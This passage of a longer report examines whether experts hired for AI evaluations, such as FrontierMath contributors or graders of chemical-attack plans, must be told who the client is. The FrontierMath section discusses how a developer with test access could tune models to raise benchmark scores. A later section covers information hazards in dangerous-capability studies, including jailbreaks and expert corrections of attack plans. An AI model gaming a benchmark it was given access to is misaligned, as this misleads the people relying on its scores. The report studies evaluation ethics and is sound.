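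An organisation that removes experts' names before sharing their data may still have to tell them about the recipient. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU agency passed some of the comments it had collected to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of people's names. The court held that the agency's duty to tell people about the recipient did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the definitions are the same. People can also ask later who received their data. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the court held that someone who asks is generally entitled to the recipients' names, not only their categories.

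Market researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, because a person who knows that a bank commissioned a survey will probably think of that bank first when asked to name one. The UK's Market Research Society advises that researchers must name a client if it is a data controller, supplied the contact details or will receive personal data. If naming the client at the start would bias the answers, the interviewer can wait until the end, but must explain this beforehand and delete the person's data if they object after hearing the name.

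This is authorised concealment in everyday commercial use, and it shows that the practice is workable. The legal reading behind it is a little generous, though, because the controller must give its identity when it obtains the data. A 20-minute interview can plausibly be treated as a single moment, but a six-week grading contract probably can't.

### A chemist and an undisclosed company

Suppose a contractor in Ireland offers a chemist €3,000 to grade, over three weeks, 40 written procedures for making toxic chemicals. Half of the people who wrote them had help from an unreleased AI model. The model's developer is paying for the work and will use the grades to train the model's filters and to decide whether to release the model. In its invitation, the contractor mentions only "technical documents" and "a client", which it never intends to name.

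The Common Rule almost certainly doesn't bind the contractor, since no US agency is involved. Even if it did, the chemist would probably not be a subject, because her marks give information about the plans rather than about her. She could become one if the contractor also studied how chemists and police officers differ in their grading. The contractor would then have to explain the purpose, and the phrase "technical documents" would not be enough. Three weeks is too long for the exemption that covers deception subjects agree to, so an ethics board would have to approve any concealment. The board could readily approve hiding which plans had AI help, but it should not approve hiding the purpose, because the chemist can grade well when she knows it.

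The GDPR binds the contractor, but the Declaration of Helsinki doesn't cover the work, and the APA's rule would apply only if psychologists were studying the graders. Under the GDPR, the contractor must identify itself, explain why it is collecting the chemist's data and describe who will receive it. If the developer helps decide how to use her data, the contractor must name the developer at the start, so it can't lawfully keep the developer's identity from her. The contractor could avoid this by keeping control of her personal data and giving the developer only average scores for each plan, although it would be safer to take legal advice first.

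A contractor that met these duties could still leave the chemist knowing very little. The GDPR requires it to explain what it will do with data about her, but not what her work is for. A fair invitation would tell her that the documents are plans for chemical attacks, that an AI developer is paying, and that her marks will affect a release decision and help train filters. It would also tell her that some facts about the plans' authors and, if the law allows, the developer's name will be withheld until she has finished. After learning them, she could withdraw her marks.

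The graders who withdraw will mostly be those who dislike the developer, so the remaining marks may come from a panel friendlier to it. The contractor should at least report how many people left. Withdrawing also does little for the chemist, who by then has spent three weeks working for a company she might have refused. Listing the possible developers in the invitation would reduce both problems, because most people who object would decline before starting.

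## FrontierMath and contract work for unnamed clients

The chemist's contractor is invented, but some of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath were in much the same position as the chemist. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, made up of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original set for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading. Many of them didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work and would own the problems.

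### From the first problems to the apology

The problems had to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have been trained on the answers. Epoch reportedly paid between $300 and $1,000 for each. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, these covered only the problems. Most contributors apparently believed their work would stay private and only Epoch would use it.

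According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch had agreed not to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly without the company's permission. It asked for permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but got it only in time for the launch of OpenAI's o3 model on 20 December. The agreement did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

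OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. On the same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Readers couldn't tell from this that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen the solutions. According to a forum post that The Decoder cites, Epoch didn't write to the contributors about OpenAI's role either.

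An Epoch contractor wrote that post under the name "Meemi" on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Within days, Epoch published its fuller account of the deal.

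| Period | What contributors knew | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 December 2024 | Some knew or guessed that an AI company was paying | Nothing about OpenAI's role |
| 20 December to mid-January 2025 | The same, unless they noticed the new sentence in the paper | OpenAI had given "support" |
| After Epoch's fuller account | OpenAI's funding, ownership and access | The same |

Epoch's leaders have given different accounts of the first period. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had told some mathematicians it had funding from an AI lab, without naming the lab, but hadn't done so systematically. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, calls it a mistake that Epoch disclosed the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. Mathematicians who didn't suspect that an AI lab was involved had no reason to ask about it.

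### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and could read the questions and solutions, apart from a "holdout" set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing in January 2025. Epoch can use the problems to test any company's model, but can't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the material, but the agreement was only verbal.

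Epoch's early statements about the holdout set were confusing. Besiroglu described it as unseen by OpenAI and wrote as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score for o3 was accurate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Epoch then explained that OpenAI would receive the 50 holdout questions after all, but not their solutions.

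In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argues that the 50 problems are not a holdout, because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve them. That is possible, but Romer has no evidence that OpenAI did it. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

OpenAI has since been more open to outside checks than Romer expected, at least for later models. It gave Epoch AI access to GPT-5.4 before release, and Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the model's scores on problems to which OpenAI had different levels of access. On the first three tiers of difficulty, OpenAI had all 290 private questions and 237 of the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55%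 of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

Neither difference is statistically significant. The Tier 4 result is reassuring because Romer's objection doesn't apply to problems that OpenAI has never seen. But the samples are small. A rough 95% interval for the ten-point gap on the easier tiers runs from about 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to about 25 points in favour of the others, so having the solutions could still give a sizeable advantage. These results don't settle whether o3's score was sound.

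Contributors might object to OpenAI's access to the problems even if the company never trained on them. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a post from early 2025, argues that a company can use a good test to check its methods while it is building a model. If it can run the test at any time, it can try many changes and keep those that raise the score. A test that Epoch ran only on finished models would be much less useful for this. One reply objects that OpenAI could have set aside some of its own data or hired mathematicians itself, so the problems probably saved it little time. Nat McAleese of OpenAI also wrote that the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, though his statement doesn't cover later models.

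It is therefore uncertain how much the access helped OpenAI. For consent, it matters more that a mathematician worried about faster AI progress could reasonably have wanted to know about the access before writing a problem.

### How strong the complaints are

Meemi's post is good evidence on the central facts, because Epoch soon confirmed that OpenAI had paid, that it had access to most of the data and that many contributors hadn't known. Meemi had heard about the access only second-hand and said so.

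Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics, gave the most direct account of what contributors would have done. She reported that six of them had told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because six people are at most a tenth of the contributors, those with a grievance were probably the most likely to talk to her, and they were answering a hypothetical question in the middle of a scandal. Being unsure is also different from refusing. Even so, several contributors evidently considered the access relevant to their decision, which would have been enough to meet the Common Rule's test of what a reasonable person would want to know, if the rule had applied.

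In a comment under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a mathematician who had contributed to FrontierMath wrote that the project clearly had an industry sponsor, though this was implied rather than stated, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. The mathematician thought the work helped safety less, relative to capabilities, than their other research did. They drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and later thought staying had been the right decision.

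This is only one person's comment, and it doesn't fully support either side. The sponsor mattered enough to this contributor that they nearly quit. Yet they stayed, which suggests that Epoch might have lost fewer people by being open than it would have feared. They also had to guess who the sponsor was, and a colleague who guessed wrong couldn't have taken the sponsor into account when deciding whether to stay.

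The harshest public criticism came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims that human-level AI is near, who told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". He objected that OpenAI had made the model look closer to human-level intelligence than it was. He may have had a point about the missing details, but his complaint isn't evidence of what the mathematicians would have agreed to.

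The secrecy may also have affected how much mathematicians were paid. Some people will accept less from a nonprofit than from a company like OpenAI, and a mathematician who took $500 for a problem as a contribution to public research might have asked OpenAI for more. There is no evidence on how many accepted less for this reason.

### No bias that secrecy would have reduced

Epoch's defence is mostly that good benchmarks are expensive and that, of the several possible funders it had approached, OpenAI offered both money and technical expertise. Besiroglu added that everyone had thought of FrontierMath as a test from the start, and that OpenAI had supported the idea of a holdout set. The contract kept Epoch from naming OpenAI to contributors, but Epoch was free to tell all of them that some AI company was paying and failed to do so. Epoch concedes that its communication should have been "more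 systematic and transparent", and Besiroglu wrote that openness with contributors should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal.

None of these explanations mentions bias. The secrecy was commercial confidentiality, and calling it developer blinding would be misleading. Knowing the sponsor could have biased contributors, since a mathematician who dislikes OpenAI might put less effort into a problem, and an admirer might avoid topics where its models are weak. But to prevent this, Epoch would have hidden the sponsor's identity from every contributor until the problems were finished, then told them all. Instead, it told people who asked. The secrecy ended when OpenAI launched a product, and even then nobody debriefed the contributors.

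Tier 4 provides a crude check on whether writers produce worse problems when they know the sponsor, because Epoch developed it in 2025, when OpenAI's role was already public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch fixed or removed 128 of the original 300 problems (43%) and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4 (38%). Those error rates are worryingly high for a famous benchmark, but the rate wasn't higher in Tier 4, whose writers could easily have known who was paying. This is weak evidence, since Tier 4 is harder and may have had a different review process, but it gives no support to the idea that ignorance of the sponsor made the problems better.

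Epoch could have used authorised concealment under the contract it had signed, at least for the sponsor's name. An invitation could have said that an AI company was paying and that Epoch would name it once the company agreed. Epoch would probably have needed better terms to tell contributors that the company would own the problems and see the solutions, because Besiroglu said the contract also barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's access. Epoch was in a reasonable position to ask for those terms. A clause that hides the client's name for a few months does contributors some harm, but it is much easier to justify than one that hides who will own and read their work.

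### Whether Epoch kept its promise

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised that all future contributors would be able to see information about industry funding and data access before taking part. It kept this promise for the 2025 FrontierMath Symposium, a two-day retreat where several dozen mathematicians were to finish the Tier 4 problems. On the event's page, which mathematicians could read before applying, Epoch named OpenAI as the funder and said that OpenAI had access to the problems, except for a held-out set.

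Epoch was still strict about keeping the problems secret. Scientific American reports that participants had to sign an agreement to communicate only through the messaging app Signal, because an AI model might scan ordinary email and pick up the questions. An organiser can evidently protect a test from leaks without hiding who is paying for it.

In June 2025, Sevilla also committed Epoch to keeping ownership of new benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them. Epoch's next large mathematics project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, tests models on questions that no mathematician has yet solved. Each question comes with a "verifier", a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced the project's pilot, begins by acknowledging a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. In it, Epoch also promises to sell access to the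 verifiers on uniform terms and never exclusively. A buyer that solves a problem must tell Epoch and the problem's author, who shares the right to publish the solution. Authors can also keep researching their own problems.

These terms are much better for contributors than the original FrontierMath's, but OpenAI is still the only company with special access. Epoch AI disclosed in *About FrontierMath* in July 2026 that nobody else had bought the verifiers, and it still says so on the current project page. Other companies can buy access, so Epoch has arguably kept its commitment. But a mathematician who objects to helping OpenAI in particular would still need to know that only OpenAI has this access.

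In one advertisement, on the website of the popular mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Epoch AI invited people to propose problems in return for a paid contract. The advertisement named neither Schmidt Sciences nor OpenAI. This doesn't necessarily break the promise, because it may have appeared before OpenAI's purchase, and Epoch could still explain the funding before anyone signed. But a sentence about the funding would be easy to add, and contributors wouldn't have to look for the information elsewhere.

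Epoch AI also publishes a list of its funders and clients, *Funders*, which includes three OpenAI projects: the original benchmark, the verifiers and a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch says there that it is committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, but that it may leave engagements under $30,000 off the list. That threshold is a sensible way to keep the list short, but a $20,000 contract that gives a company access to problems could matter more to someone deciding whether to write them than a million-dollar grant for unrelated work. The list is therefore a useful check, but it can't replace telling contributors directly.

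Epoch now discloses far more than it did in 2024, and the remaining gaps are small and easy to fix.

### Code names and unnamed clients

Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit specialists for AI companies, often for code-named projects. Suppose a lawyer joins "Project Heron", an invented name. She learns that she will write legal questions and a checklist for marking the answers, but not which company wants them or why.

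The code name may have a good commercial reason. If rivals learn that a developer is hiring 200 tax lawyers, they can guess what its next product will do. The code name could also serve as developer blinding when the lawyer grades answers, provided that she learns the developer's name afterwards and doesn't ask the model who made it.

The lawyer also can't tell from the task whether she is doing evaluation or training-data work. A developer could use her checklist to measure what a finished model can do, or to train a model by rewarding it each time its answer satisfies the checklist. The two uses conflict, because a model trained on her questions will probably do better on them than on new ones, which makes them a poor test.

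A client that wants a test therefore has its own reason to promise not to train on the questions, while one that wants training data can't promise that. If an invitation is vague, the lawyer should probably assume that her work is for training, since companies like Handshake earn a great deal from training work. FrontierMath suggests that she should also ask about repeated testing while the developer is still building the model. This use falls between testing and training, and a promise not to train on her questions wouldn't rule it out.

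A worker who can see the model may still not know who wants the results or why, as in Meta's tests of other companies' chatbots. Those tests looked like safety work, but a company might test its rivals' chatbots to make its own safer, to find out where it is behind, or to embarrass a competitor. A worker might be willing to help with the first of these but not the last.

Letting experts ask questions helps little unless someone with authority answers them. FrontierMath's contributors could at least learn from Epoch that an AI company was paying, if they thought to ask, but when Kittel objected to her Mercor contract, an AI assistant replied. If the terms are as narrow as Mercor says, it could say so plainly in the contract, which would resolve most of the dispute. A scholar would still need to know who the client is to check whether licensing her papers to them conflicts with her agreements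 with a publisher or university.

Secrecy can create conflicts of interest that the expert has no way to declare. A professor whose research is funded by one AI developer could unknowingly grade that developer's model, or help its main competitor. If asked, she would honestly say she knew of no conflict, and her answer would not reveal the one she had. If the contractor won't name the client to her, it should at least ask which companies she has ties to and keep her off their projects.

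The confidentiality clause determines what a worker can say if something goes wrong. The FrontierMath agreements covered only the problems, so a contributor could complain publicly about the funding without breaking them. If the agreements had also covered the sponsor's identity or the project's existence, the same complaint could have been a breach of contract, and the other contributors might have learned about the funding much later. A contractor has a strong case for keeping test questions secret, and a fair one for keeping a client's product plans secret until launch. It has a much weaker case for stopping a worker from discussing her pay, the kind of work she did or what the contractor told her about its purpose. She also needs to be able to show the contract to a lawyer, and to tell her employer enough about the work to find out whether she is allowed to do it.

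## Refusing the work and what an expert must know to do so

A conscientious objector refuses, on moral grounds, to take part in something that others expect or require of them. The term is best known from military conscription, where an objector may go to prison. A virologist offered a contract to grade an AI evaluation can turn it down without giving a reason, and she usually loses only the fee. But if she objects to one company, she can't act on that objection without knowing whether that company is the client.

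### What experts object to

Experts may object to a particular company, to faster AI progress in general, to military or surveillance use, or to producing dangerous knowledge. The table lists the minimum an expert needs to know to refuse on each ground. The entries are judgements, not legal requirements.

| Objection | Least the expert must know | What organisers could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
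| A particular company | Who built the model, who is paying and who gets the results, or a short list of candidates | The version, the study arm and, until the work ends, which candidate it is |
| Faster AI progress | Whether anyone may use the work to train a model, or to test one still in development | The company's name |
| Military or surveillance use | Whether the developer supplies armed forces, police or intelligence agencies, and what limits it has agreed with them | The names of particular customers |
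| Producing dangerous knowledge | What kind of material she will write, improve or read, how dangerous it could be and who will receive it | The dangerous details and the company's name |

The last row matters most to elicitors. A chemist who will grade a plan for making a toxic gas may refuse to correct mistakes in it, so an invitation to "work with a model on toxicology" is too vague for her to decide whether to accept.

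One person can have several of these objections. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. In her resignation letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she also called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea". A promise that her work had no military use would have addressed only the first of these objections.

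Many such objections are about complicity. How much responsibility an expert shares for a client's wrongdoing depends on how much her work contributes to it, how directly the work leads to the harm, and what she knew or could easily have found out. If a contractor hides the client from her, she is hardly to blame for what the client does. But people also care about what they have helped bring about. If she later learns that she spent a month helping a company she opposes, knowing that it wasn't her fault won't comfort her much.

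Her refusal may not change the outcome, since the contractor can hire somebody else. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973, in which George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job researching them or leave it to a keener rival. Williams thought that a theory on which George should take the job simply because the results would be better leaves out his integrity. Readers still disagree about what George should do, but he can consider the question because he knows what the laboratory makes.

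### Project Maven

The main precedent is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, with Google as a contractor. In late 2017, Laura Nolan was leading a team that ran part of Google's cloud infrastructure when a colleague told her that the team would have to help build data centres for classified information. She recalls in an interview for the Internet Health Report (2022) that she asked why Google needed anything so complex and expensive, and the colleague told her about Maven. She later resigned. Her team's task was only indirectly connected to the drones, and she might not have learnt its purpose if she hadn't asked.

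Another group of Google engineers knew enough to refuse to build an "air gap", a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive military contracts. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), a senior executive then said the feature would be postponed. Thousands of employees also signed a letter, reprinted by IT-Online (2018), asking Google's chief executive to cancel Maven and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they wrote that they could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties".

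By May 2018 the petition had nearly 4,000 signatures, according to Gizmodo (2018). About a dozen employees were resigning, and Fortune (2018) lists a lack of transparency among their reasons. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), an executive later appeared to hedge on whether the company would cut all ties with the project.

The signers of the Maven letter mainly wanted Google to stop the work. In August 2018, about 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding to know what they were building. It concerned Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that most employees had learnt of from the press. In the letter, which Gizmodo published, they complained that they lacked the information to make "ethically-informed decisions about our work, our projects, and our employment". In November, *We are Google employees* (2018) cited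 both Maven and Dragonfly and asked for a say in such decisions as well as information about them.

Jack Poulson, a research scientist who worked on search at Google, asked the company's head of AI whether Google planned to go ahead with Dragonfly and whether his own work would contribute to censorship and surveillance in China. *Tech workers now want to know* (Conger and Metz, 2018) reports that the executive showed him a draft company email. It said Google should not give every employee "100 per cent transparency", because it had to respect customers' confidentiality and leave its product teams free to innovate. Poulson quit the next day. Those are reasonable grounds for withholding some information, but Poulson had asked about one product and his own part in it, and Google could have answered him without disclosing every customer's confidential information to all its staff.

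Google also depended on people who had much less chance of finding out. In October 2017 it sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, which splits work into tiny tasks for people online. The workers labelled buildings and other objects to train Google's software to tell them apart. An account executive at Figure Eight told The Intercept (2019) that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military. Customers could choose whether to identify themselves, and most stayed anonymous.

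A former worker said that Figure Eight usually gave a reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product "to help machines recognize it". Such an explanation can be true without helping a worker decide whether to refuse. For example, an expert marking plans for chemical attacks could be told that the work is "grading technical documents".

The account executive also said he knew of no discontent among the workers after the news about Maven came out. That is poor evidence that they didn't mind. They worked separately in many countries, and some may never have connected the pictures they had labelled with a news story about the Pentagon. Others may have needed the money too much to complain. The Google engineers who refused could do so because they knew what the air gap was for, but they were also in a far stronger position than the workers, so information doesn't fully explain the difference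 between the two groups.

Experts in AI evaluations have scarce skills, as the engineers did, but contractors often hire them on terms closer to those of the Figure Eight workers.

### Refusals in 2026

In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. According to a BBC report cited in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work") (王, 2026), the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It also includes wording against using the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and others signed similar contracts. Anthropic refused such terms, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk.

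More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter opposing the deal. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent it and resigned after it went ahead. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google never announced the deal internally and that he learnt of it from a group chat late at night. Another DeepMind researcher told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that many colleagues still didn't know about it. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned over the contract, according to Telecomlive's *Google promised never to build AI weapons*. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, left in October, the same month as Liguori.

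Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, gives staff safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Turner acknowledges that an ethics review apparently led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract, so its internal checks sometimes work.

These resignations suggest that an expert may need to know more than who the customer is. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them. If that is right, Google couldn't tell a virologist how the military would use the model she was testing, even if it wanted to. But it could tell her that the military was a customer and that the contract allowed a very broad range of uses.

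What an expert knows about a company can also go out of date. In February 2025 Google removed from its website a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. A red teamer who joined a long project in 2024 because of that pledge would have been relying on a promise that no longer applied. Organisers should tell experts about changes like this while the work is under way.

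DeepMind staff who want to form a union have asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. In a vote limited to members of one union, 98% backed the campaign for recognition. A right to refuse would help most if it came with a right to know, since employees can't object to a project they have never heard of. Organisers of the Dragonfly protests warned in a 2018 email that relying on individual protest "assumes employees know about a project to begin with" (quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company's Secret, Censored Search Engine*).

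All these people were employees, not outside experts recruited to evaluate a model. A contractor who refuses one project gives up much less than an engineer who leaves a career at Google, so outside experts may refuse more readily. But hundreds signed the 2026 letter, and only a handful are known to have resigned. Most experts who dislike a client would probably still take the work, especially if it looked like safety testing.

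### Does hiding the client take away the power to refuse?

An expert is entitled to refuse work she thinks is wrong, but she can do so only if she knows the fact that makes it wrong in her eyes. An organiser who hides that fact may therefore get her to do work she would have refused, without her noticing.

An expert who knows that a client's name is being withheld can still refuse by turning down every unnamed client. But if she objects to only one company in ten, she also loses the work of the other nine, while a colleague with no objections loses nothing. If she can't tell from the invitation that anything is missing, she can't protect herself even this way.

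A developer might reply that safety testing reduces harm whoever commissions it, and that if a company is going to release a model anyway, it is better for a competent virologist to look for dangers first. This argument is serious and would persuade many people who dislike the company.

Developers can also use evaluation data to improve the model. Amazon and OpenAI used the results of expert testing to make their products safer, which most objectors would presumably welcome. But a set of hard virology questions with good answers can also show a developer which training methods make a model better at virology. Even a result used only for safety can help a company launch a product sooner, because a good safety report removes a reason for delay.

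Whether the work does more good than harm therefore depends on who gets the data and what they may do with it, and an unnamed client withholds those facts. Even if the developer is right about the benefits, it can state them in the invitation as a reason to accept the job and let the expert decide.

Another reply is that some experts may choose not to know whose model they are grading, because they want to judge it fairly or because they don't care. Organisers should respect that choice, but experts must actually have it. Authorised concealment gives them the choice, but the Figure Eight workers never had it.

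Turner takes a harsher view of not knowing in his essay. He criticises senior colleagues who had pledged not to support autonomous weapons but stayed after the Pentagon deal, and writes that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". This is fair to someone who avoids a fact because learning it would oblige them to act, but not to a grader who accepts blinding for three weeks to make her marks more accurate and then reads the debriefing. The criticism would fit her better if she strongly suspected that the client was a company she had sworn never to help and took the job without asking.

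The third reply is that full information is impossible because any work may be used in ways nobody foresaw. This is plainly true of general-purpose AI. Liguori started at DeepMind working on systems for routing electricity through the power grid. The researcher who spoke to Fortune feared that improvements made with good intentions might now help harm people.

An organiser that can't predict every use can still disclose the uses it has already planned. Google, for example, knew in October 2017 why it wanted labelled satellite images. An organiser can also disclose what rights it is keeping. Without forecasting anything, it can tell experts whether it will use their marks in this study and then delete them, or may use them for any purpose and pass them to any customer. These are very different offers. If anything, uncertainty about future uses is a reason to state the terms more clearly, because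 the expert will have no say later.

The three replies help to justify hiding a company's name for a limited time from experts who have agreed to it, but none of them justifies hiding a known purpose. An expert isn't entitled to every customer's name or product plan, and an organiser can usually answer a moral objection by disclosing only a general category, such as "the developer supplies armed forces".

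### When objectors leave the panel

Naming the developer can bias the evaluation, because some experts will decline when they hear the name and those who remain may give different ratings than the full panel would have. Losing a few experts doesn't necessarily bias the result, though. *The presentation of a web survey* quotes survey researchers who explain that bias arises when people's reasons for taking part are related to what is being measured. If the experts who decline would have given the same ratings as everyone else, the panel gets smaller but its average stays about the same.

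Suppose that an organiser invites 40 experts to rate, from 0 to 10, how severe a model's dangers are, and that 10 decline on learning which company made it. All the numbers here are invented. The 10 would have given an average rating of 7, and the other 30 give an average of 5. The full panel's average would have been (10 × 7 + 30 × 5) ÷ 40 = 5.5, but the organiser reports 5.0. In general:

fall in the average = share who decline × (decliners' average − remaining experts' average)

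Here that is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If the company had set its danger threshold at 5.3, disclosing its name would have turned a fail into a pass. A company with a bad reputation could gain from disclosure, because its harshest critics would refuse the work.

Whether 5.5 is the better answer depends on why the decliners gave 7. They might distrust the company, in which case losing them removes some developer bias. Or they might know more about how attackers work, and the panel has lost its best judges. Developer blinding would help separate these explanations. Experts who don't know which company it is can't raise their scores out of distrust for it, so any gap that remained under blinding would have to come from something else, such as a stricter view of danger in general.

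Hiding the name might not keep all 40 experts either. An invitation from "an AI company we can't name" may put off the same wary people. If 6 of those 10 refuse, the average is (4 × 7 + 30 × 5) ÷ 34, or about 5.2.

| Invitation | Experts who take part | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody declines | 40 | 5.5 |
| Company not named, 6 decline | 34 | 5.2 |
| Company named, 10 decline | 30 | 5.0 |

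Survey research gives some idea of how large such effects are. Groves, Presser and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias*, mailed a survey to people whose support for the March of Dimes, an American health charity, was already known. Each copy named either the charity or the University of Michigan as the sponsor. More people replied when the sponsor was the university, and their answers were more representative on questions linked to support for the charity.

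This supports the worry about disclosure, because the more partisan name produced a more skewed sample. But supporters of the charity were also more likely than others to reply when only the university's name appeared, and by the same margin. A neutral name reduced the bias without removing it. A contractor that hides an AI developer's involvement could have the same problem if the work mostly attracts people who like AI.

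*The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys* (Tourangeau, Presser and Sun, 2014), however, notes that recent research had often found quite modest effects from revealing a survey's topic or sponsor, although many people expect large biases. *Sponsor Prominence and Responses Patterns to an Online Survey* (Klofstad, Boulianne and Basson, 2010) reports on a survey of staff and students at an American university about transport on campus. The sponsor's prominence had no significant effect on how many people responded, but it did affect how many gave up partway through. Organisers of AI evaluations should therefore count the experts who leave during the work as well as those who decline at the start.

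None of these surveys involved asking people to spend weeks helping a controversial company. Experts might react much more strongly to a developer's name than the public does to a charity's. They are also harder to replace. Survey researchers can send another thousand letters, but there may be only a few dozen people who can judge a plan for recovering a particular virus, and losing ten of them would harm the evaluation.

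Selection matters less when a study compares two arms, because an equal fall in both averages cancels out, as a shared developer bias does. It matters most when organisers compare ratings with a fixed threshold, as they often do when a single panel judges a model's overall danger.

Readers can still judge how much the missing experts matter if the organiser reports how many declined. In the invented example, 30 experts gave an average of 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. If all 10 decliners had given 0, the full average would be 3.75, and if all had given 10, it would be 6.25. That range is wide, but all of it is below a threshold of 7. With a threshold of 5.3, the decliners could change the result, so the organiser would need to find out more, for example by asking them to rate one harmless sample plan and comparing their ratings with those of the experts who stayed. A developer that hides its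 name may have fewer experts decline, which would narrow the range, but some of its ratings will come from people who would have refused had they known who it was.

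## Dangerous knowledge and the case for secrecy

Besides preventing bias and protecting a client's business, secrecy can reduce information hazards, which are the risks of true information reaching people who could misuse it. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities create such hazards, and a developer might argue that its own name is part of the information it has to protect. That argument gives some reason not to name a model in public, but much less reason to withhold the name from the experts who test it.

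### What an attacker could use

Expert corrections may be the most dangerous thing these studies produce. A plan that a novice writes with a chatbot usually contains mistakes, and an attacker who found it might not know which parts to trust. Once a virologist has marked the mistakes, the attacker can see what to fix.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 small teams plan attacks in fictional scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Eight experts in biology or security scored the plans and then met for two days. For each plan, the experts who had given the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons. No plan was rated satisfactory, so the plans would have been of limited use to an attacker, but a record of the experts' discussion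 could have been much more useful.

A jailbreak is hazardous because people can use it without understanding why it works. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known one can speed up misuse, and they recommend strictly controlling access to such findings. Details of an unreleased model's safeguards would help an attacker prepare before launch, although the developer would still have time to change those safeguards.

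An alarming answer from a chatbot doesn't always add to the danger. Mouton and colleagues found nothing in their chat logs that seemed more harmful than what was already online, and the team with the best plan got its biology mainly from careful reading of published papers. But that study used models from summer 2023. Models in 2026 are far more capable, so organisers can't assume that their answers add as little danger.

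### Giving each person only part of the material

Compartmentalisation means giving each person only the information that their task needs. In an evaluation of attack plans, the division might look like this.

| Person | Needs | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Technical grader | Her part of the plan and the marking guide | The rest of the plan and any jailbreaks |
| Security grader | The target, the logistics and a verdict on whether the science works | The technical procedure |
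| Red teamer | The model, useful facts about its safeguards and a secure way to report | The corrected plans |
| Statistician | The scores and a code for each study arm | The text of the plans |

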